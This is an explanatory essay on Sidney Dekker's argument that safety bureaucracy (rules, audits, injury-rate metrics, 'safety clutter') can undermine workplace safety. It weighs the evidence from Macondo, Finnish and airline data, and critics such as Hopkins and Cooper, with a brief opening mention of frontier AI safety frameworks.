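# Sidney Dekker on the bureaucratization of safety, and what it means for AI safety frameworks

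## What did Dekker mean by the bureaucratization of safety?

The bureaucratization of safety is an organisation's growing reliance on hierarchy, specialised safety staff, formal rules and measurable reporting to manage safety. On building sites and in hospitals, its familiar products include induction courses, risk assessment forms, audits and signs that count the days since the last injury. In 2014 the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued that such measures had reduced harm, but that past a certain point adding more of them works against safety. He was writing about industries such as construction, oil and aviation. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, have since begun to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from those models. If Dekker's argument also applies to these companies, adding more safety paperwork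 could eventually work against safety there too.

Dekker is a professor at Griffith University in Brisbane, where he founded the Safety Science Innovation Lab. He studied psychology in the Netherlands, earned a doctorate in cognitive systems engineering (roughly, the study of how people and complex technology work together) at Ohio State University, held a chair at Lund University in Sweden and flew Boeing 737s for an airline. Some people in the safety profession dislike his views. According to EHS Today's *Safety 2014* (2014), a few people walked out of a keynote he gave to safety professionals in June 2014, although he had opened by acknowledging that workplace deaths and injuries had fallen to very low numbers.

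In *The bureaucratization of safety*, published in *Safety Science*, Dekker (2014) defines bureaucratization by hierarchy, specialization and division of labour, and formalized rules. He says it has accelerated since the 1970s. He also describes "bureaucratic accountability", the activities through which members of an organisation must account for the safety performance of the people they are responsible for, whether a unit, a team or a site. One example is a site manager sending head office a monthly injury rate.

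*Employees* (Dekker, 2014), a companion article published the same year in the practitioner magazine *Professional Safety*, gives a more pointed definition. It defines bureaucratization as the administrative governing, by members who are "not necessarily representative", of the relationship between the means an organisation dedicates to safety and the ends it pursues. In other words, the people who decide what counts as a safety measure need not do the dangerous work themselves or resemble those who do.

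In his *Safety Science* paper, Dekker credits bureaucratization with reducing harm and with bringing standardization, transparency and control. He objects to its "secondary effects", which run against its own goals. He lists diminishing returns from safety initiatives, bureaucratic entrepreneurism and pettiness, an inability to predict unexpected events, structural secrecy (the organisation's own divisions keep knowledge of risk from those who need it), "numbers games" with statistics, new safety problems, constraints on people's freedom, diversity and creativity, and hampered innovation. Some of these damage the case for bureaucracy more than others. An employer might well accept some pettiness or lost creativity in exchange for fewer injuries. Dekker's argument depends most on the claims that bureaucracy makes unexpected events harder to foresee and creates new hazards, because those effects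 would defeat its purpose of making work safer.

### What drives it

Some of the growth in safety bureaucracy comes from what Dekker calls a moral commitment to stop hurting and killing people at work. He names four other drivers, of which regulation is the most familiar. He cites Townsend's count, in which the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008 while the number of regulations interpreting and applying them rose a hundredfold. An industry of auditors, trainers, accreditors and consultants grew up around these rules. In aviation, the safety researcher René Amalberti found that regulators and others produced more than 200 new policies, rules and pieces of guidance a year while the accident rate stayed flat. Nobody really knows which rules produce the safety, so nobody removes the old ones and the rules accumulate.

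Liability and insurance arrangements also encourage bureaucratization, because a written procedure can serve as evidence to a court or an insurer that the company took precautions, whether or not anyone on the site reads it. In his 2017 book *Safety Anarchist*, Dekker suggests that bureaucracy and compliance now seem to have less to do with workers' safety than with their employers' liability.

Contracting out is another source of bureaucracy. A company that runs an operation through layers of contractors and subcontractors cannot watch the work directly, so it asks for injury rates, proof of a safety management system, and a completed questionnaire before the contractor may bid. Some clients require a third party to vet suppliers, and the supplier pays an assessment fee and an annual membership fee. Dekker reports that the number of companies with occupational health and safety certification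 in 116 countries rose from 26,222 in 2006 to 56,251 in 2009. This is a fair measure of bureaucratic accountability, since a certificate exists to satisfy somebody outside the company, but it doesn't show whether the certified companies became safer or how much of the paperwork their workers found useless.

The last driver is technology for surveillance and data storage. Companies can now monitor behaviour and record incidents far more cheaply than before, and many have committed to a "zero vision", the goal of no injuries. To pursue that goal, companies must measure every minor injury, and cheaper measurement makes the goal seem attainable. Both require people to capture, tabulate, store and report the results.

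Dekker gives the example of a professional who surveys wildlife in Australia for environmental impact studies. The surveyor described having to wear a hard hat in treeless fields, along with steel-capped boots, safety glasses, high-visibility clothing and sleeves buttoned at the wrist. Dekker points out that this outfit may bring on dehydration and heat stroke sooner in that climate.

### Fewer laws, more rules

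If regulation is a driver, governments could write fewer rules. Many have tried, and the result has surprised them. *How deregulation can become overregulation* (2020), by Størkersen, Thorvaldsen, Dekker and one other researcher, examined two Norwegian industries under functional regulation, in which the state sets a goal, lets each company decide how to reach it, and then checks that the company has a system for doing so. It drew on 2017 interviews with 35 employees of salmon farming companies and 10 navigators of coastal cargo ships.

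They traced three mechanisms by which simple laws turned into elaborate company rules. First, work on the water varies from day to day and leaves little for an inspector to check, so companies described it in documents that an auditor could read. Second, managers were unsure what the law required and feared blame. One fish farm manager said that if something went wrong on a task that had no procedure, "one gets hung". Third, companies bought standard systems because auditors would recognise and approve them. Shipowners in particular bought cheap ready-made packages, often written for larger vessels with more complicated work, and one crew had to replace its simple sheets with 23 binders. When an audit found a fault, adding another procedure was the easy way to close the case.

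The study is good evidence of how people inside such companies explain the growth of their rules. It is weaker evidence that deregulation caused that growth, because it has no comparison group of similar companies under detailed state rules. The authors also state that their material is negatively skewed, since for this paper they used only what interviewees said about overregulation. Even so, the paper includes a few favourable views. One fish farm manager described internal rules much stricter than the government's and thought them "for the best for the people".

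In *Safety after neoliberalism*, also from 2020, Dekker turns the finding into a political argument. By neoliberalism he means the preference for privatization, free markets and deregulation that has dominated since the 1980s. On his account, when governments withdrew from detailed inspection, rulemaking moved to companies without decreasing. Companies wrote rules for themselves and for one another, and in one western country about 60% of rules now come from industry. Dekker sees modern safety management, with its internal rulebooks and its market in audits and accreditation, as largely a product of this retreat. He adds that workplace death rates have been roughly flat since. In Britain, he reports, the annual rate has stayed between 0.45 and 1 death per 100,000 workers since the 1980s, though it could have halved within that range. He concedes that other explanations are possible, such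 as a natural limit to progress in industries that are already very safe.

This account is somewhat at odds with the 2014 article, where the growing number of government regulations is itself a sign of the problem. But in both, a company has to prove to somebody that it has complied, and documents are the accepted way to do so, whether the state writes a thousand detailed rules or a single broad duty.

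### Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety Differently

Dekker's argument draws on a much older one about bureaucracy in general. The German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as administration through hierarchy, specialised offices and formal rules, which is efficient because it treats cases alike. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) trace back to Weber the observation that these same features produce side effects that work against the organisation's objectives.

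The other influence is Erik Hollnagel, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, who had named two ideas of safety, Safety-I and Safety-II. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* set them out for air traffic management shortly before Dekker's paper appeared. A later version for health care, by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), explains the contrast using an activity that fails once in 10,000 times. Safety-I defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators study the one failure, look for the broken component or human error, and remove the cause or add a barrier. They give almost no attention to the 9,999 successes, because they assume that these happened when everybody followed the plan.

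Safety-II starts from what goes right, and defines safety as the ability to function as required under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel and his co-authors argue that work usually goes well because people continually adjust it to the circumstances, and that the same adjustments cause failures when they combine in an unlucky way. An organisation that suppresses variation to prevent failures may therefore also suppress what makes work succeed. They still recommend combining Safety-II with Safety-I, which they think handles many adverse events adequately.

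The contrast relies on a distinction from ergonomics between work-as-imagined, or work as managers and procedures describe it, and work-as-done, or work as people actually carry it out. For example, the clinical guideline for a patient who arrives at an emergency department with asthma may run to fifty pages or more. A doctor who read it all and applied everything in it to each such patient would have almost no time left to treat them, so the doctor relies on training and uses the parts that fit. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, stress that one can describe this difference without insisting that one side is right and the other wrong. Dekker and Pitzer similarly object to the vocabulary of compliance, because calling the gap a "violation" passes a moral judgement and hides the adaptations that get work done under limited resources and conflicting goals.

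Dekker calls his own programme Safety Differently, and it shares a good deal with Safety-II. Both look for safety in what people can do, and trace the faith in compliance to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, the early twentieth-century search for the one best way to perform each task. In *Safety II professionals* (2020), Provan, Woods and colleagues, including Dekker, group the two as theories that favour "guided adaptability" over centralized control. Critics also group them, as in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), which treats them as branches of a single "New View".

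Hollnagel and Dekker explain different things, however. Hollnagel explains how good and bad outcomes arise, and he moves beyond Safety-I because he thinks modern work has become too complex for anyone to prescribe in full. Dekker's argument about bureaucratization concerns organisations and the insurers, clients, auditors and courts around them. It explains why procedures multiply even where the people who write them do not expect anyone to use them. Someone could hold either view without the other. If a hospital adopted Safety-II but recorded successes on forms as long as its old failure forms, Dekker's objection would still apply. Someone who defines safety as having few accidents could also agree with Dekker that too much paperwork helps to cause them.

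### People as a solution to harness

The *Professional Safety* article describes the history of the field as an unresolved disagreement about how to see workers. Before the Second World War, a psychologist named Vernon studied 50,000 injuries and blamed most of them on workers' carelessness and inattention. During the war, nearly all American army pilots, skilled or not, reported making errors with their cockpit controls, and engineers concluded that they should change the controls. Dekker thinks bureaucratization tends to bring back the earlier attitude, because requiring people to comply with fixed rules treats them as "a problem to control". He wants safety professionals to see them as "a solution to harness".

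In practice this means asking other questions. When a worker does something unsafe, Dekker wants the observer to find out why it made sense at the time, since it probably makes sense to others as well. When work departs from the rule, he suggests regarding the workers as finishing the design of a procedure that was imperfect to begin with. And he asks whether an organisation measures safety mostly as an absence of bad events, or whether it looks for the presence of "positive capacities" in its people and teams. Those he names are:

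- the capacity to question continued success, and not to take it as a guarantee of future safety;
- the capacity to say no in the face of acute production pressure;
- the capacity to bring in fresh perspectives on a problem and to listen to "the voice from below".

One might call these abilities an organisation's risk capacity. They are harder to count than injuries, and the article does not explain how to measure them. In 2021 Dekker and Tooma proposed a "capacity index" to replace incident-based metrics, though organisations would have to report the index too.

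Dekker does not call for abolishing rules. He writes that they save time and effort, spare people from solving the same problems again, clarify responsibilities and make work more predictable. He is also wary of experts, who can mistake a run of success for proof that a method is risk-free, and whose exceptional competence often goes with taking greater risks. His "most useful prescription", which he takes from Amalberti, is a balance between bureaucratically controlled safety and worker-managed safety, but he gives no formula for finding it. His later work is more combative, as the title *The Safety Anarchist* suggests, but he wants his anarchists to oppose "petty rules and coercive compliance", and a chapter of the book distinguishes anarchism from anarchy.

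In *Creating an Effective Safety Department*, a chapter of his *Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'*, Dekker recalls that his own airline once had a safety department of one person. He says this could be good, because it kept safety from turning into a bureaucracy that everyone else could ignore. But it could also leave the company knowing little about its own risks and unable to respond properly to an incident.

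## How does paperwork come to displace attention to risk?

Paperwork displaces attention to risk partly by taking up time, since a supervisor who is filling in a form is not watching the work. But most of the secondary effects on Dekker's list do damage by changing what workers report, what managers know, and what everybody accepts as proof that a job is safe.

### Numbers games

Many companies sum up their safety performance in a single figure, the total recordable injury rate. Under American rules an injury or illness is recordable if it involves loss of consciousness, medical treatment beyond first aid, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job. The company counts these cases over a period and calculates:

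Total recordable injury rate = (recordable injuries × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers who suffer a recordable injury each year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) reports that clients use the rate to choose contractors, employers use it to evaluate managers, and it can affect insurance premiums.

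A manager can lower the injury rate by preventing injuries or by recording fewer of them, which is often easier. Dekker mentions companies that test workers for drugs after an injury, which discourages reporting, and others that reclassify injuries or misuse "modified duties" for injured staff. Workers also have their own reasons not to report. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian safety inspectors, Provan recalls field staff who told him they reported only what they couldn't hide, such as broken equipment that the engineers would notice anyway. He thinks this happens when people expect every report to lead to a judgement about why they broke the rules.

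In an invented example, two building sites each work 400,000 hours in a year, and each has eight recordable injuries. Workers at site A report all eight, which gives a rate of 4.0 injuries per 200,000 hours. At site B the whole crew loses a bonus when somebody is hurt, so workers report only three injuries and the rate is 1.5. A client who compares the two rates will hire site B's contractor, and site B's managers will never investigate the causes of the five unreported injuries.

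Even if both sites reported honestly, comparing their rates would be unreliable, because much of the rate is chance. Hallowell and colleagues calculate that if a company has one injury in 200,000 hours, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying rates that fit the result) runs from 0.18 to 5.66. Two injuries in the next 200,000 hours would double the company's rate, but the change would not be statistically significant. By the same formula, site B's rate of 1.5 has an interval of about 0.5 to 4.4, which includes site A's 4.0. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees working for a year.

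The researchers also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They describe the rate as "96-98% random", meaning that their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials. Past rates were reasonably useful for predicting future ones only with at least 100 months of data. The researchers found no association between the rate and deaths.

That last finding needs more caution than the others. Deaths are rare enough that ten companies' records might not reveal a real link. *Safety metrics*, an article in the British safety practitioners' magazine SHP, cites US mining research on a very large dataset in which past injury measures do predict fatal events. But the article also calls the rate an unreliable measure of performance, because companies under-report injuries and misclassify their severity.

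### Structural secrecy

Bad news can also fail to reach the right people when nobody is hiding it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. In an organisation divided into levels, departments and specialities, specialists who notice a problem pass on a summary in the form the next level requires. Their doubts get lost along the way, and the people at the top receive a completed document. Before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster rockets' manufacturer advised against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know anyone had objected.

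Contracting out makes this worse. Dekker and Pitzer argue that each participant in a network of contractors sees the risks in its own part of the system but loses sight of risks further away. A client can ask for more reports, but the contractors write them with the same limited view. Inspections don't necessarily help either. Provan and Rae describe roadside crews who maintain water systems and move around so much that even their own company's staff must phone the supervisor to find them. The crew therefore knows that a visitor is coming, and the visitor may write a satisfactory inspection report about work that is done differently on other days.

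### Fantasy documents

Lee Clarke and Charles Perrow used the term "fantasy document" for a plan that bears little relation to real conditions and is rarely tested against them. Emergency plans are especially likely to become fantasy documents, because a company may keep one for decades without facing the emergency it covers. Meanwhile, the plan satisfies the regulator and lets managers regard the danger as dealt with. Dekker and Pitzer observe that organisations tend to consider a risk under control once they have completed an exercise such as an audit, a probability calculation or a safety case (a written argument that a facility is safe enough to operate).

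BP's plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico is a notorious example. The US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill reported in 2011 that BP had copied part of the plan's wildlife section from government websites without checking whether it applied to the Gulf. As a result, the plan listed walruses, sea lions and sea otters, none of which live there.

### Bureaucratic entrepreneurism

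Dekker uses "bureaucratic entrepreneurism" to mean, roughly, that a safety bureaucracy creates demand for more of its own work. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and union officials. An employers' representative said that method statements, which set out the steps, hazards and precautions for a risky job, had grown to between 60 and 90 pages, so nobody read them. Companies then added a short card covering the same hazards for workers to complete before each task, but kept the method statements as well. One contractor had four or five external auditors a year, each with different ideas about what a safety system should contain, and staff constantly revised the system to suit them.

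Nobody in these stories set out to create useless work, but organisations ask for solutions from the same people who produce and check documents. For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months and observed more than 240 hours of safety work. The professionals often could not say what a task was for, and the researchers found an absence of work directed at reducing safety risks to workers. The sample was small, though, and a professional may also reduce risk indirectly, for example by persuading a manager to buy better equipment.

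### Rules that create hazards

The wildlife surveyor risked heat stroke because a rule written for other places required protective clothing. In an emergency, following a rule that doesn't fit the situation can be fatal. Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded in 1988, and 167 people died. Workers had learned to gather in the accommodation block and wait for rescue, and smoke killed most of those who stayed there. Many of the survivors had climbed down or jumped into the sea. In the Mann Gulch forest fire in Montana in 1949, a foreman burned off a patch of grass and lay down in the ashes, which he had not been trained to do. He survived, but 13 firefighters died. Dekker cites both disasters as evidence that compliance can harm safety. But they are memorable partly because the usual response failed, and they don't show how often the same response saves lives.

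Less dramatic conflicts are probably more common. In their talk, Provan and Rae describe a job in a shallow confined space that takes two and a half times as long when the worker has to wear a harness and line meant to stop a fall. If managers insist on the harness but allow only enough time to do the job without it, the crew must either rush or leave the harness off when no one is looking. If they leave it off, the managers no longer know how the work is really done, and the written procedure makes this harder to notice.

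### Safety work and the safety of work

An organisation could correct most of these problems if it could easily see which of its activities prevented harm. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, explain why it usually can't. Safety work consists of activities whose main purpose is to manage safety. The safety of work is the prevention of injury itself, which depends on things like the tools, the surroundings, the way people do the task and whether anyone is nearby to help. Their model divides safety work into four kinds:

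- social safety work, which affirms that people value safety, such as opening a meeting with a "safety moment", a brief remark or story about safety;
- demonstrated safety work, which proves safety to outsiders, such as writing a method statement because an inspector will ask for it;
- administrative safety work, which sets up and runs the rules and the management system, such as compiling injury statistics;
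- physical safety work, which changes the work environment, such as fitting a guard to a machine.

Only physical safety work acts directly on the danger. Other kinds of safety work depend on a longer chain of effects. An induction course, for instance, must change what workers know, that knowledge must change what they do on site, and the change in behaviour must make an accident less likely. Any of these steps may fail, and an inspector can seldom check them, as on the Norwegian fish farms. But a completed induction leaves a record, so organisations and regulators look at that, and evidence that safety work was done replaces evidence that the job itself is safe.

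On Rae and Provan's account, safety work may be necessary even if it prevents no injuries. It helps people make sense of safety when the danger is uncertain. It also convinces customers, regulators and others that a company is doing enough, and without their confidence the company could not carry on its business. This makes the model more forgiving than Dekker's talk of pettiness. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a post on a blog critical of the safety profession, rejects the model's four categories altogether, arguing that safety is about helping people tackle risk and that none of them captures this. One could reply that the model describes what organisations do in the name of safety, whether or not they ought to.

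### How clutter builds up

Companies keep safety activities that don't work for much the same reason that aviation keeps its old rules. In 2018 Rae, Provan, Dekker and one other researcher used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make operations safer. Their mainly conceptual study drew on organisations they had studied to explain how clutter arises and why it stays. But Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues point out in *Safety clutter* that the 2018 study gave little guidance on how to identify clutter within a particular activity.

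Duplication, the simplest source of clutter, occurs when several activities serve the same function, like the card on top of the method statement. Generalisation means applying a rule beyond the setting that justified it. Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, describes companies that required written permits for high-risk jobs, thought the permits worked, and extended them to every job. Workers became very efficient at completing permits and stopped treating the really dangerous jobs differently. Over-specification turns a simple precaution into an elaborate procedure. Provan once came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop. The researchers' podcast episode *What is safety clutter?* also covers symbolic use, where people do an activity for what it expresses. The safety moment is a likely example, since Rae says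 in the talk to inspectors that he has never met anyone who seriously believes it makes people safer.

In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a colleague at Griffith University, explained why clutter persists. In all the organisations the group studied, managers could add a safety activity without evidence that it worked, but they needed strong evidence to remove one. Every accident, audit and safety meeting is also an occasion to add something, while few occasions prompt anyone to remove something. Provan found that a manager who proposes dropping a form may appear not to care about safety, and people worry about who will be blamed if an accident follows. One company required drivers to complete a form with their route and planned breaks. It still required the form after installing equipment that tracked every vehicle around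 the clock, until Provan asked why.

Raheemy and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026, using three focus groups of construction safety practitioners and visits to 11 working sites. According to AIHS's summary of their work, *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), companies often responded to a serious event with a blanket requirement, which then applied to jobs that didn't have the risk.

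Provan tells a story about a form that had lost its purpose. Managers at a mine assured him that their pre-task risk cards were working because people filled them out. He and the company went through the previous month's roughly 8,000 cards and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, to report a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he did it and went back to ticking the boxes.

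Provan, who runs a safety consultancy, says clutter makes organisations less safe because workers who see many pointless requirements assume the important ones are pointless too. That is plausible, and the mine illustrates it well. But Raheemy and colleagues say more evidence is needed to show that clutter directly causes serious injuries, and Lim and colleagues note that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter. Some of it may protect people in ways its critics have missed.

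### The Macondo blowout

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the well released almost five million barrels of oil over about three months. Two years earlier, BP had warned that it had "too many risk processes" and that these had become "too complicated and cumbersome to effectively manage". Dekker, quoting the warning from a 2011 *Fortune* article, adds that the company celebrated measurable safety successes while its understanding of engineering risk across its many contractors had apparently eroded. Dekker and Pitzer write that the blowout followed six years supposedly without incidents or injuries.

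A company with a good injury record can still have a disaster because the two involve different dangers. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and cuts, which are fairly frequent and usually hurt one person. Process safety concerns containing dangerous substances and energy to prevent fires, explosions and blowouts, which are rare and can kill many people at once. Handrails and gloves help with personal safety, while sound well design and pressure tests help with process safety. The injury rate mostly measures personal safety. An abnormal pressure reading on a well injures nobody, so it isn't counted, however serious the danger it indicates.

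After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel had already concluded that the company mistook improving personal injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety at its American refineries. Dekker and Pitzer suggest that years without incidents can also make people feel invulnerable, so they do not believe warnings.

The evidence from Macondo falls short of proving that paperwork caused the blowout. BP wrote the warning about risk processes, but the rig with the good record belonged to the contractor Transocean, so the two facts describe different organisations. Other companies with cumbersome procedures and low injury rates have never had a blowout. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Dekker and Pitzer make this criticism of the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who wrote that senior visitors to the rig missed a chance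 to avert the disaster hours beforehand, when they failed to look further into a pressure test.

The presidential commission's findings only partly fit Dekker's account. The commission described safety systems and their backups failing at critical moments, poor planning by managers away from the rig, and poor coordination between the teams on it. The crew misread the pressure test, which should have revealed that the well was not sealed. A written procedure might have helped most here, but the commission found that neither government regulations nor written industry protocols contained a standard one for running or interpreting the test.

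## How strong is the evidence, and does the alternative work?

Dekker's argument would be much stronger if companies that report few injuries had more deaths. Dekker and Pitzer say the data show this, citing one study of Finnish industry and another of American airlines. For Finland, they report a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and fatalities, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They take this to mean that construction sites that reported fewer incidents had higher fatality rates.

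### Fewer injuries, more deaths?

In the Finnish study, *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) used figures for whole industries, not individual sites, from 1977 to 1991, and treated construction and manufacturing separately. They related each industry's fatality rate to its non-fatal accidents and to measures of economic activity. If the figures were annual, as seems likely, there were only 15 data points per industry. Fatal and non-fatal accidents moved in opposite directions, but the relationship was statistically significant only in construction, so the −0.82 figure is presumably for construction.

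The pattern across sites can reverse across years. In an invented example, careful building sites record 8 injuries per 100 workers in a boom year, while careless sites record 12 and have twice as many deaths. In a slump that follows, workers at both kinds of site fear for their jobs and report half as many injuries, while deaths rise by half. The sites with fewer recorded injuries are still the safer ones in each year. But the industry's totals show injuries falling as deaths rise, and anyone who read them as a comparison of sites would wrongly conclude that the careful sites were more dangerous.

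Something like this may have happened in Finland. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that the fatality rate in construction rose as the volume of building fell, and they warn that non-fatal accident statistics partly reflect how people come to record accidents. *Long-term development of occupational accidents in Finland* (1982) had already described accident numbers as very sensitive to the economy. The inverse relationship also did not hold for Finnish work as a whole. According to *Statistics 2005-2006*, from the trade union federation SAK, the accident rate halved between 1980 and 1996 and fatal accidents followed the same pattern.

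The correlation supports the hypothesis that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes, which is how Saloniemi and Oksanen interpret it. If they do, a manager can't take a falling number of cuts and sprains as proof that deaths will fall too. But the correlation doesn't show that reporting fewer injuries makes a site deadlier.

The airline study does compare individual companies, but the relationship is weak. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), measured danger as the chance of dying on a flight picked at random:

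Mortality risk per flight = full-loss equivalents ÷ number of flights

A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one full-loss equivalent, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2. For major American carriers between January 1990 and March 1996, the correlation between risk measured this way and the rate of non-fatal events was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with ten airlines a correlation would have to reach about 0.63 in either direction.

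The death rates were largely due to chance. Barnett and Wang counted 15 accidents with passenger deaths in 44.7 million flights by the large established airlines between 1987 and 1996. USAir accounted for more than half of the full-loss equivalents, but if all the airlines had been equally safe, there would still have been about a one-in-nine chance of one having a share that large. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been roughly a fifth of the other airlines'. Barnett and Wang conclude that non-fatal events don't help measure an airline's current safety, though they still want safety staff to learn from every one. Dekker and Pitzer say that passengers run a higher risk of death on an airline that reports fewer incidents, which makes a weak correlation sound like advice on which airline to choose.

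Aviation also complicates the claim that progress has stalled. Amalberti saw a flat accident rate despite all the new rules. But Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* reports a later study by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, which found that the worldwide risk of death per boarding fell by about half every ten years for five decades, to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Fatal crashes are so rare that a decade can look flat, or worse than the last, by chance. Better engines, navigation and training may explain the decline as well as the rules do, so it doesn't prove that the rules worked, but it does show that a heavily regulated industry can keep getting safer.

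### What studies of safety work have measured

Dekker and Pitzer also argue that some cherished safety programmes achieve little, citing a ranking of safety measures in construction. Hallowell and Gambatese (2009), in *Construction Safety Risk Mitigation*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. A panel of ten estimated how much each measure would reduce various safety risks. They put support from senior managers and the careful selection and management of subcontractors at the top, and recordkeeping, accident analysis and emergency planning at the bottom.

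These are the judgements of ten experienced people, and nobody checked them against injuries or deaths. Some of the ranking is also awkward for Dekker, because companies often select subcontractors using the questionnaires, certificates and injury rates that he counts among the causes of bureaucratization. A measure such as emergency planning might look poor on average because it matters only when something goes badly wrong.

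The evidence on injury reporting is thin too. Dekker and Pitzer quote a US Government Accountability Office review that found little research on whether safety bonuses discourage workers from reporting injuries, though several experts thought bonuses for low injury rates might.

Observation gets closer to what people do. In the 2019 ethnography of safety professionals, Provan and colleagues also found that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice, and that organisational obstacles made it hard for the professionals to get physical changes made to the workplace. This suggests that safety departments produce some of their paperwork because they lack the power to make other changes, since a professional who cannot get a machine replaced can still write a procedure for using it. The study had no comparison with companies that do less administration, so it cannot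 show whether their workers are safer.

Ben Hutchinson, a doctoral student at Dekker's laboratory who also works as a safety manager, has studied safety plans and audits. In 2022 he, Dekker and Rae argued that writing a safety plan can take the place of removing the risk it describes. Their later paper, *Audit masquerade*, raised similar doubts about the auditors who check such plans. Peter Bateman of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard* summarises the research as finding that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster and served more as a source of comfort. If the audit criteria don't match a company's particular risks, its staff can close every corrective action without fixing the real problem.

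Blewett and O'Keeffe (2011) had independently reached much the same view. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* called the auditing of safety management systems a ritual, and listed failures that included paperwork produced for the audit's sake, a lack of worker participation and the pursuit of a good score as a goal in itself. Together these studies are reasonable evidence that many audits examine the wrong things. They don't show that companies have more accidents as a result, and even a minor finding, such as a missing signature, sometimes means that somebody skipped a check.

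The University of Colorado group has tried to connect clutter with serious injuries and deaths, whose rate in North American construction has stopped falling. Raheemy and colleagues argue that planning and checking the controls on high-risk jobs competes with other safety demands for the same limited attention. They distinguish pure clutter, which has little value even when done well, from conditional clutter, a useful activity made wasteful by its design or use. A hazard briefing in a language the crew doesn't speak would be conditional clutter, and the company should translate it rather than drop it. They warn that cutting too broadly may weaken real protection.

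They also cite earlier work from the field which found that serious injuries and deaths in construction mostly happen when the controls that act directly on the hazard are missing or insufficient, or when the work plan is "absent or not followed". The first condition supports Dekker's wish to turn attention from forms to physical danger, but the second is what someone who believes in rules would expect.

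### The case for following rules

The best-known defender of rule compliance is Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist whose reading of Macondo is criticised by Dekker and Pitzer. In a 2010 paper he argued that frontline workers should not base safety decisions primarily on their own assessment of the risk, first of all because they may not fully understand the hazards or the controls already in place. A worker who can see an unguarded edge can't see how close a pipe is to bursting. Hopkins regards risk management and rule compliance as complementary, because engineers analyse the danger and the person who must decide on the spot follows a rule based on that analysis.

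Dekker and Pitzer present this as a holdover from Taylor's scientific management, which assumed that planners were clever and workers were not. Their better reply is that although accident reports usually mention a broken rule, people also break rules on uneventful days, so finding a violation before an accident proves little. One would need to know how often accidents follow compliance and how often they follow non-compliance, in similar conditions. They add that no procedure can specify every circumstance in which it applies, so following one well takes skill.

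Both points are sound, but they leave Hopkins's worry about invisible hazards largely unanswered. A skilled crew may adapt a procedure sensibly to the hazards it can see and still disable a protection whose purpose nobody explained. The demand for proper comparisons also applies to Dekker's own cases of people who died because they complied.

Dekker and Pitzer make two concessions that narrow the dispute. They accept that whether a practice still improves safety depends on how safe the industry already is, and on whether the danger is to one person or to the whole plant. A firm with no system for isolating electrical equipment may benefit enormously from a simple rule, while the hundredth rule at a well-run refinery may add nothing. They also say that the checklist surgical teams complete before an operation has improved patient safety, and that it often works because the moments before surgery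 are an "island" of calm and stability. Once a patient starts bleeding unexpectedly, flexibility and expertise matter more. On this view, Hopkins is right about some tasks and Dekker about others, and a company has to work out which kind of task it is dealing with.

### Safety-II without outcome data

Dominic Cooper, who works for the safety consultancy BSMS, wrote the most direct attack on the alternative. In *The Emperor has no clothes* he describes Safety-II, Safety Differently and related approaches as untested propositions. He argues that they have no practical methods of their own and rely on traditional ones for actual safety problems. He found no peer-reviewed evidence that they reduce incidents or injuries, though regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had taken an interest in them. Some of their appealing ideas, such as involving employees and seeing people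 as a solution, were already part of conventional safety and of national safety laws.

Cooper also calls the approach circular. He thinks it means pushing a system towards its limits until something fails, which then requires more controls and so more bureaucracy. This objection is weaker, because it relies on one writer's description of resilience engineering (the research tradition behind Safety-II) as working as close as possible to the boundary of failure. Hollnagel's definition, the ability to succeed under varying conditions, doesn't require this.

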